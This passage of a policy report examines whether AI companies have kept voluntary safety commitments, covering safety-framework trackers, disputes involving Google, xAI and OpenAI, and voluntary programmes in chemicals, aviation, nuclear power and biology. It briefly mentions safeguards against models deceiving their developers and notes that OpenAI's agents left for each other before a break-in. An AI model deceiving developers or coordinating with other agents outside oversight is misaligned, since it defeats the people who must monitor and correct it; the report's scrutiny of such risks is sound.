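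By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of the 12 were original signatories, the same number as had at least partly complied by the deadline, so it seems that no company that missed the deadline completely has published one since. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026.

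The promise can have prompted at most seven of the ten frameworks from original signatories, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs when they signed. The four later signatories had less time, since the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page did not list them until three days before the deadline.

Publishing a framework was only part of the Seoul promise, which also covered thresholds and halting work. METR checked which frameworks contained these elements.

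| What the company has published | Signatories, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Sixty per cent of the signatories had a framework, but only 40 per cent had written down when they would stop developing a model. METR checked whether each condition was present but did not assess how firm it was, and it made its count before Anthropic weakened its pause promise in February 2026.

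Reviewers have criticized the contents too. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, although it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found that thresholds were rarely numerical. Its reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, that outsiders don't know who at Google could halt a release against the executives' wishes, and that xAI has nothing linking a crossed threshold to a decision.

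It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic told the institute that it had put most of its policies into practice, and the index lists Meta in the same category. It lists OpenAI, Google and xAI as still putting theirs into practice, two years after they signed the Seoul commitments.

### The AI Safety Index and other trackers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

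| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
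| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Only Meta's grade rose between the two editions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had already announced the December results, presenting them as evidence of structural weaknesses and a widening gap between the best companies and the rest.

The index measures how safely reviewers think companies behave, not whether they keep their promises. A company could keep a weak promise and still get an F. The index also rewards companies for agreeing with the institute, because one indicator is whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. Another is whether they answered the institute's survey. Two indicators out of 37 can't explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences. The institute acknowledges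 that it can't verify what companies report about themselves.

Rankings also depend on what a tracker measures and when. The study of the White House commitments used evidence up to the end of 2024 and ranked OpenAI first. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. Among the six companies that took part in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to last in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. A company's high score for keeping its promises in 2024 may therefore be weak evidence of how well it keeps them in 2026.

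No comparable scorecard for the September 2026 accord appears to exist yet.

### Three disputed cases

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised the White House that it would publish reports, including safety evaluations, on all significant new public releases within the commitments' scope. In Seoul it had also agreed to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments and how outsiders such as governments took part in testing. Google published a short report about three weeks after the release and added more detail later.

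In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, to name the outside bodies that test its models, and to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. Google had described the model version it released in March as experimental. It replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute.

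The lawmakers were more convincing about the purpose of the promise, because a safety report is most useful when people start using the model, whatever label the company gives the model. But neither document sets a deadline for the report, so Google could publish late without clearly breaking its word. The timetable the lawmakers asked for would have prevented the dispute.

xAI published a framework on the day of the Seoul deadline, but it was a draft that applied to future models. The company said it would release a revised version within three months, by 10 May 2025. xAI missed that date, as The Midas Project publicly pointed out, and offered no public explanation at the time. The finished framework is dated 20 August, 102 days late. xAI had already released a major new model, Grok 4, in July.

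This is the clearest breach of the three, because xAI set the deadline itself and no definition was in dispute. It eventually published the document after a long delay. The delay mattered because xAI released Grok 4 before finishing the rules that were supposed to govern such releases.

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project accused the company of skipping safeguards that its own framework required at that level to protect against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers. California's SB 53 already required OpenAI to follow its published framework, so the group alleged that the company had broken the law as well as its promise.

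OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself over long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its internal experts that this model could not. No regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on the complaint.

OpenAI's reading of the framework may be the intended one, but the company explained the ambiguity only when it applied the rule to a model it wanted to release. Its defence also relied on indirect tests of long-term autonomy. A neutral reader would struggle to decide the case without the internal evidence.

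Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that such outcomes are predictable when companies write their own safety rules and judge their own performance. She does not blame negligence. The Google and OpenAI cases support her argument because each company relied on its own interpretation of a term that nobody else had the authority to define. The xAI case shows that a company can also break a precise promise, but observers could confirm that failure just by checking the date.

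### The record for each kind of promise

The evidence is strongest for publishing documents and weakest for pausing.

| Promise | Best available measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Informing governments | 2 of 16 White House signatories could show it by the end of 2024; at least 4 had American testing agreements by May 2026 | What they shared, how early, and whether they left out bad results |
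| Funding safety research | 12 of 16 could show some research | How much they spent and whether the promise increased it |
| Publishing a safety framework | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories by December 2025 | Whether staff follow it under pressure |
| Pausing on dangerous results | 8 of 20 had written conditions for halting development by December 2025 | Whether a failed test would make any of them stop |

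Companies now inform governments more than they did in 2024, when Britain was struggling to get early access to models. But they do more in practice than their written policies require. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents or dangerous capabilities, although California law already obliged it to report some incidents. In its framework, Google says only that it aims to share relevant information if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that Google has not contained. Meta promises to give authorities summaries of its internal-use risk assessments "as appropriate", and the institute found no commitment from xAI. Without a written rule, staff have to decide during an incident whether to inform officials.

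Information sharing between companies is just as hard to assess. The Frontier Model Forum said in February 2026 that its members had successfully shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it did not say which members or what they had shared.

A company can clearly break a promise to fund safety research only if it promised a specific amount. The main example of such a promise is OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its computing power. Most other companies promised no amount, so the available evidence can't show that they broke their promises.

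Companies have weakened their promises to pause before anyone has properly tested them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. Counting breaches would miss most of this decline, because a company that openly rewrites a promise has not breached the new version.

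### What predicts whether companies comply

Membership of an industry body has the strongest statistical link with compliance. In the study of the White House commitments, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies earned points on two of the 30 indicators largely for belonging to the forum, but those points do not explain the gap, as the averages would be about 73 and 42 per cent without them. In the 2026 index, the four members also ranked above the five non-members.

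Membership may still not be the cause, because the forum's members are mostly rich frontier companies with large safety teams and a lot of public attention. A fair test would compare companies before and after joining, but nobody appears to have done this.

The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments also scored higher, averaging 69 per cent against 45 per cent for the next eight. But six of the seven were forum members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the average for the next eight, so signing early probably made little difference by itself. Inflection is a poor test case, though, because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

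Signing the Seoul commitments doesn't predict good conduct very well either. Mistral and Z.ai signed but have no framework, and their scores in the index are similar to those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which didn't sign.

Cost explains some of the record, but whether a company benefits from the promised action seems to matter at least as much. Every company described what its models could do, which helps sales, and most could point to some safety research. Far fewer gave officials access to unreleased models, and the promise to pause, which could be the most expensive, is the one the leading companies have weakened. Companies also did poorly on some inexpensive promises. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, and half the signatories earned nothing for rewarding outsiders who find faults, although such programmes cost little by these companies' standards.

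Precise promises clearly help outsiders detect failure, but there are too few of them to tell whether precision makes companies more likely to comply. Comparing breach rates would also favour vague promises, because breaches of them are harder to prove. OpenAI's computing pledge and xAI's three-month deadline look worse than a general promise to advance safety research, but a company could do almost nothing and still not provably break the general promise.

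A similar difficulty is that studies based on public evidence find more compliance where companies publish more. xAI also took more than three months after the public complaint to finish its framework, which suggests that public criticism has limited effect on a company willing to ignore it.

There is better evidence that deadlines influence companies. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their first frameworks between 3 and 10 February 2025, near the end of the almost nine months they had to do so. The deadline very likely influenced that timing. Other companies missed it, and they faced no penalty and were given no new deadline.

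The 2026 accord promised outside audits but gave no date for them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force set a deadline, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has named an auditor by then, but they will not know how much the auditor may examine unless the company publishes the terms.

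## What voluntary pledges achieved in other industries

The AI companies' commitments are barely three years old, and nobody measured the companies' conduct before they signed. Older industries offer better evidence, because researchers have sometimes compared companies that joined a voluntary programme with similar ones that stayed out. Most of these studies concern pollution, as large American factories have had to report their toxic emissions every year since 1987.

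### Whether joining a programme changes conduct

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt ten principles and six codes of practice. The codes covered more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to talking to a factory's neighbours, but each company chose how far to cut its emissions. Companies graded their own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when researchers examined the programme a decade later.

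In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care had reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. After weighting each chemical by its toxicity, they estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level and tracked the scores from year to year.

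Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. A stricter analysis, which in effect compared companies before and after they joined or left, found no significant difference. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

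Comparing companies that joined a pledge with those that did not can mislead in two ways. *Selection* occurs when the companies that join were already different from the rest. Suppose the companies that sign a pledge were already cutting emissions by 6 per cent a year and the others by 2 per cent. The pledge would then appear to add four percentage points a year, even if it changed nothing. *Free-riding* makes a pledge look less effective, because poor performers join to improve their reputation but do little to earn it.

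King and Lenox found signs of free-riding. Companies were more likely to join if they were large, had well-known names, or polluted more than others of similar size in the same sector. King and Lenox wrote that membership could act as a "smoke screen", since outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all of them had signed the same codes. They also noted that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

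By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry representative quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and need clear and impartial checks on compliance.

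### The dispute over 33/50

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, inviting companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. It offered public recognition and technical help in return. Releases fell by more than the targets, and for some years 33/50 seemed to prove that voluntary programmes worked.

However, the agency had measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) traces how researchers' estimates of the programme's effect changed. Khanna and Damon credited it with reducing participants' toxic releases by about 28 per cent in its first three years. Innes and Sam also found an effect, mostly in 1991 and 1992. But Vidovic and Khanna later found that companies had made most of the reductions before the programme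 existed, which suggests that many joined to claim credit for work they had already done.

Gamper-Rabindran then found that the apparent benefit in the chemical industry vanished when she left out two ozone-depleting substances, which companies had to phase out anyway under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. Bi and Khanna (2012) recorded which individual factories took part, since a company could join while some of its plants did not. Their results were more favourable to the programme. On balance, 33/50 probably reduced some releases, but by much less than the headline figures.

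Companies in the program also faced the threat of regulation, because the EPA had announced plans before the launch to regulate most of the same chemicals under the Clean Air Act. Coglianese and Nash report that companies made larger cuts in states where environmental groups had more members, perhaps because new rules seemed more likely there.

The threat of a law gives companies a financial reason to act voluntarily. If a new law would cost a company $10 million, and the company thinks the law has a 40 per cent chance of passing unless it acts, it gains by spending up to $4 million on a voluntary effort that would prevent the law. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, it should spend no more than $1 million. But the same incentive leads a company to prefer a cheap pledge to an effective law whenever the pledge is enough to satisfy legislators.

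### What reviews of many programmes found

*Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) assesses the total effect of such programmes by how many companies join and how much each one changes. If companies responsible for a tenth of emissions join a programme and cut theirs by 5 per cent, the total falls by only 0.5 per cent.

Voluntary programmes tend to attract few participants and to change their behaviour only a little. Performance Track, once the EPA's leading voluntary programme, had about 575 members at its peak out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities, and some members had worse records on violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes can be at most a modest supplement to regulation. Where researchers did find a statistically reliable effect, it was often small. Factories certified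 under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, spent on average only one week less in breach of the rules than other factories.

Resources (2007) summarises case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan that found effects ranging from nothing to 28 per cent, with 33/50 having the largest. The energy and climate programmes all achieved less than 10 per cent, and typically about 5. Denmark gave energy-intensive companies a nearly complete rebate on a carbon tax if they signed an efficiency agreement, and made them repay all of it if they failed to carry out the agreement, but the companies still reduced energy use or emissions by only about 2 to 8 per cent. Across the programmes, stronger incentives brought in many more companies but had much less effect on how much each company did.

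Outside checks appear to help. Darnall and Sides studied more than 30,000 firms and found that non-participants performed 7.7 per cent better than participants overall, and 24 per cent better than participants in programmes where companies monitored themselves (Environmental Protection, *Study*, 2008). Selection may explain part of that gap, since companies that dislike inspection can choose a programme without it.

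### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. That airline warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

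The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. Linda Connell, a former director of its replacement, explains in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that the pilots' union objected to sending reports to the agency that punished pilots. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. The FAA pays for NASA's programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

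Anyone in aviation can send NASA a safety report, and NASA's analysts remove identifying details before they publish it. The FAA has pledged not to seek reporters' identities or use the reports to punish them. A pilot who breaks a rule can also avoid a penalty by filing a report within ten days. According to NASA, this applies only if the violation was accidental and the pilot had no other proven violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes are not protected.

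NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) credits the success of the agency's aviation safety reporting system to four design principles: reporting is voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. Its reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight. NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, and nobody can count the accidents that the reports prevented. But reports rose from none in 1975 to more than 10,000 in a typical month now, which is good evidence that people report more when the recipient can't punish them. People also file for reasons other than fear of punishment, since Connell says about 42 per cent of reports involve no rule-breaking.

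### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO describes its methods in a part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, published in May 2026.

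Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years. They compare the plant with standards that often go beyond the law, give it a numerical rating and brief the chief executive. INPO keeps the results private so that staff will speak frankly, but it gives its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, and a poor result can raise a company's premiums. If a company doesn't respond, INPO can go to the company's board and eventually suspend its membership. INPO must also make sure the regulator hears about any breach of federal rules.

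The year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time, according to Claims Journal (2010). The industry now achieves more than 93 per cent on a similar measure. The improvement is not all due to INPO, because regulation also became stricter and owners earn more when their reactors keep running. Claims Journal attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and tough private reviews rather than to federal authority. King and Lenox, drawing on the work of Joseph Rees, give much more weight to the regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

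Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania support Rees. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described them in a confidential letter to the owner's board, and a company official forwarded the letter to the regulator (Austin 1988). INPO's inspectors told the chief executive in December 1984 that the plant was getting worse. A year later they gave it the lowest of five ratings, and in April 1986 Pate went to see the company's leaders. The rating rose by one step that autumn.

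On 31 March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigation heard allegations that nearly all the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some point. INPO had spotted the decline more than two years earlier but could not make the company fix it, and the regulator's criticism in 1986 had not been enough either. The company brought in a new plant manager and started hiring widely from outside for its nuclear staff only after the shutdown.

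Government inspection continued alongside INPO's. In 1991 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found no evidence that the regulator, the NRC, was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of doing its own. That separation may now be weakening. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". It also reports that Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer inspections. New companies are also reluctant to join INPO. Only one of the nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors takes part in INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers.

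### Research paid for under threat of a levy

A blackout in November 1965 cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada, and Congress began to ask whether electricity companies did enough research. In the early 1970s, senators proposed a federal agency to do the research, funded by a levy on electricity sales. The companies created the Electric Power Research Institute in 1972 to run the research themselves.

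Members paid according to their size, so each could see that the others were contributing. Most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, and state regulators generally let them add the cost to electricity bills. A company therefore lost little by paying for research that helped the others, and had much less reason to let them pay instead.

In the 1990s, federal and state governments opened electricity markets to competition. Companies that expected to compete on price cut their research budgets, and the institute's income from members fell. It responded by letting members pay for only the programmes they wanted instead of the whole package, and by focusing more on work with quick practical results. The institute survived, but long-term research of general benefit became harder to fund. Competition was probably not the only cause, because the levy proposed two decades earlier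 was no longer much of a threat.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Other genetic research continued.

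The letter also called for an international meeting. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued detailed rules in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

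There is no well-documented case of anyone breaking the moratorium itself, but the rules that followed were harder to keep when laboratories were competing. In 1977 a University of California laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later said they had destroyed the resulting material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

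The influenza pause began after two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the heads of both teams, announced they would stop such work for 60 days. They would not make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals or experiment with the altered strains, but would keep testing viruses found in nature.

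Sixty days was too short for governments to settle new rules, and the researchers extended the pause to about a year. In January 2013 they declared it over in countries that had decided how to regulate the work. Laboratories with American funding had to wait for the US government's guidelines, which came out the following month. No signatory is publicly known to have broken the pause. However, it began only after the two most controversial experiments were complete, and journals published both in 2012. The dispute continued after the pause, and in October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for a wider group of experiments that could make dangerous viruses more harmful or contagious. It kept that restriction until December 2017.

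Several things made the two pauses easier to keep. The researchers knew each other, depended on a few public funders and had little to sell. Each pause covered only specified experiments, so related work could continue. The researchers also expected new rules or a meeting to follow, so nobody had to give up a line of research indefinitely.

### Which of these features AI commitments have

| Feature | Precedent | AI commitments |
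|---|---|---|
| Regulator that can stop the activity | Nuclear power | Partly present; the EU can restrict a model's market access, but no American regulator has a general power to halt a dangerous model |
| Recipient of reports that can't punish the reporter | Aviation | Missing in the United States, where the testing centre and the export-control bureau belong to the same department |
| Inspectors with wide access | Nuclear power | Present in part at Anthropic and OpenAI |
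| Automatic financial consequence of a bad review | Nuclear power | Missing from the shared commitments |
| Contributions set by a formula | Electricity research | Missing; the shared commitments name no amounts |
| Precisely named activity and planned next step | Biology | Present in some individual pauses, but missing from the Seoul promise |

AI companies, like nuclear operators, are few in number, which is helpful. King and Lenox name the small number of companies as one difference between INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's much larger program. Nuclear operators also believed that one accident could ruin them all. AI companies have some reason to think the same, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them.

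The greatest difference between the nuclear and AI industries is competition. Nuclear operators could lend each other inspectors because they mostly sold power in separate regions, and electricity companies reduced their joint research when they lost that protection. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers. Musk's proposal that rivals test each other's models is the nearest equivalent to INPO's peer reviews, but an engineer from a competing AI company would learn far more commercially useful information than a visiting reactor operator does. Independent evaluators therefore suit AI better, although a chief executive may take their criticism less seriously than a respected peer's.

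A confidential reporting system would be easier to copy. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other two months before the Hugging Face break-in were a near miss much like the one before the crash of Flight 514. A channel like aviation's would let individual engineers, as well as companies, report directly to a body that could neither punish the engineer nor regulate the company. That body could then warn other developers without naming the source. The reports would need tighter security than those in NASA's public database, because a description of a failed safeguard could help an attacker.

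The pauses in biology are weaker precedents for AI than they first appear. They lasted months, and no participant had to leave billions of dollars of computing equipment idle. American funders could also enforce the rules that followed by withholding grants, whereas AI companies get their money from investors and customers who mostly want better models. AI companies could more easily copy the precise wording of the biologists' commitments. Anthropic's decision in the summer of 2026 to stop using certain high-risk training environments until staff had reviewed them is closer to the 1974 letter than the Seoul promise is, because it specified an activity and a condition for resuming it.

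Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because a law made every large chemical plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. No law yet requires all frontier developers to publish comparable figures on safety spending, failed tests or incidents inside the company. Until one does, nobody will be able to compare signatories with non-signatories in the same way, and it will be hard to tell which signatories have kept their commitments.
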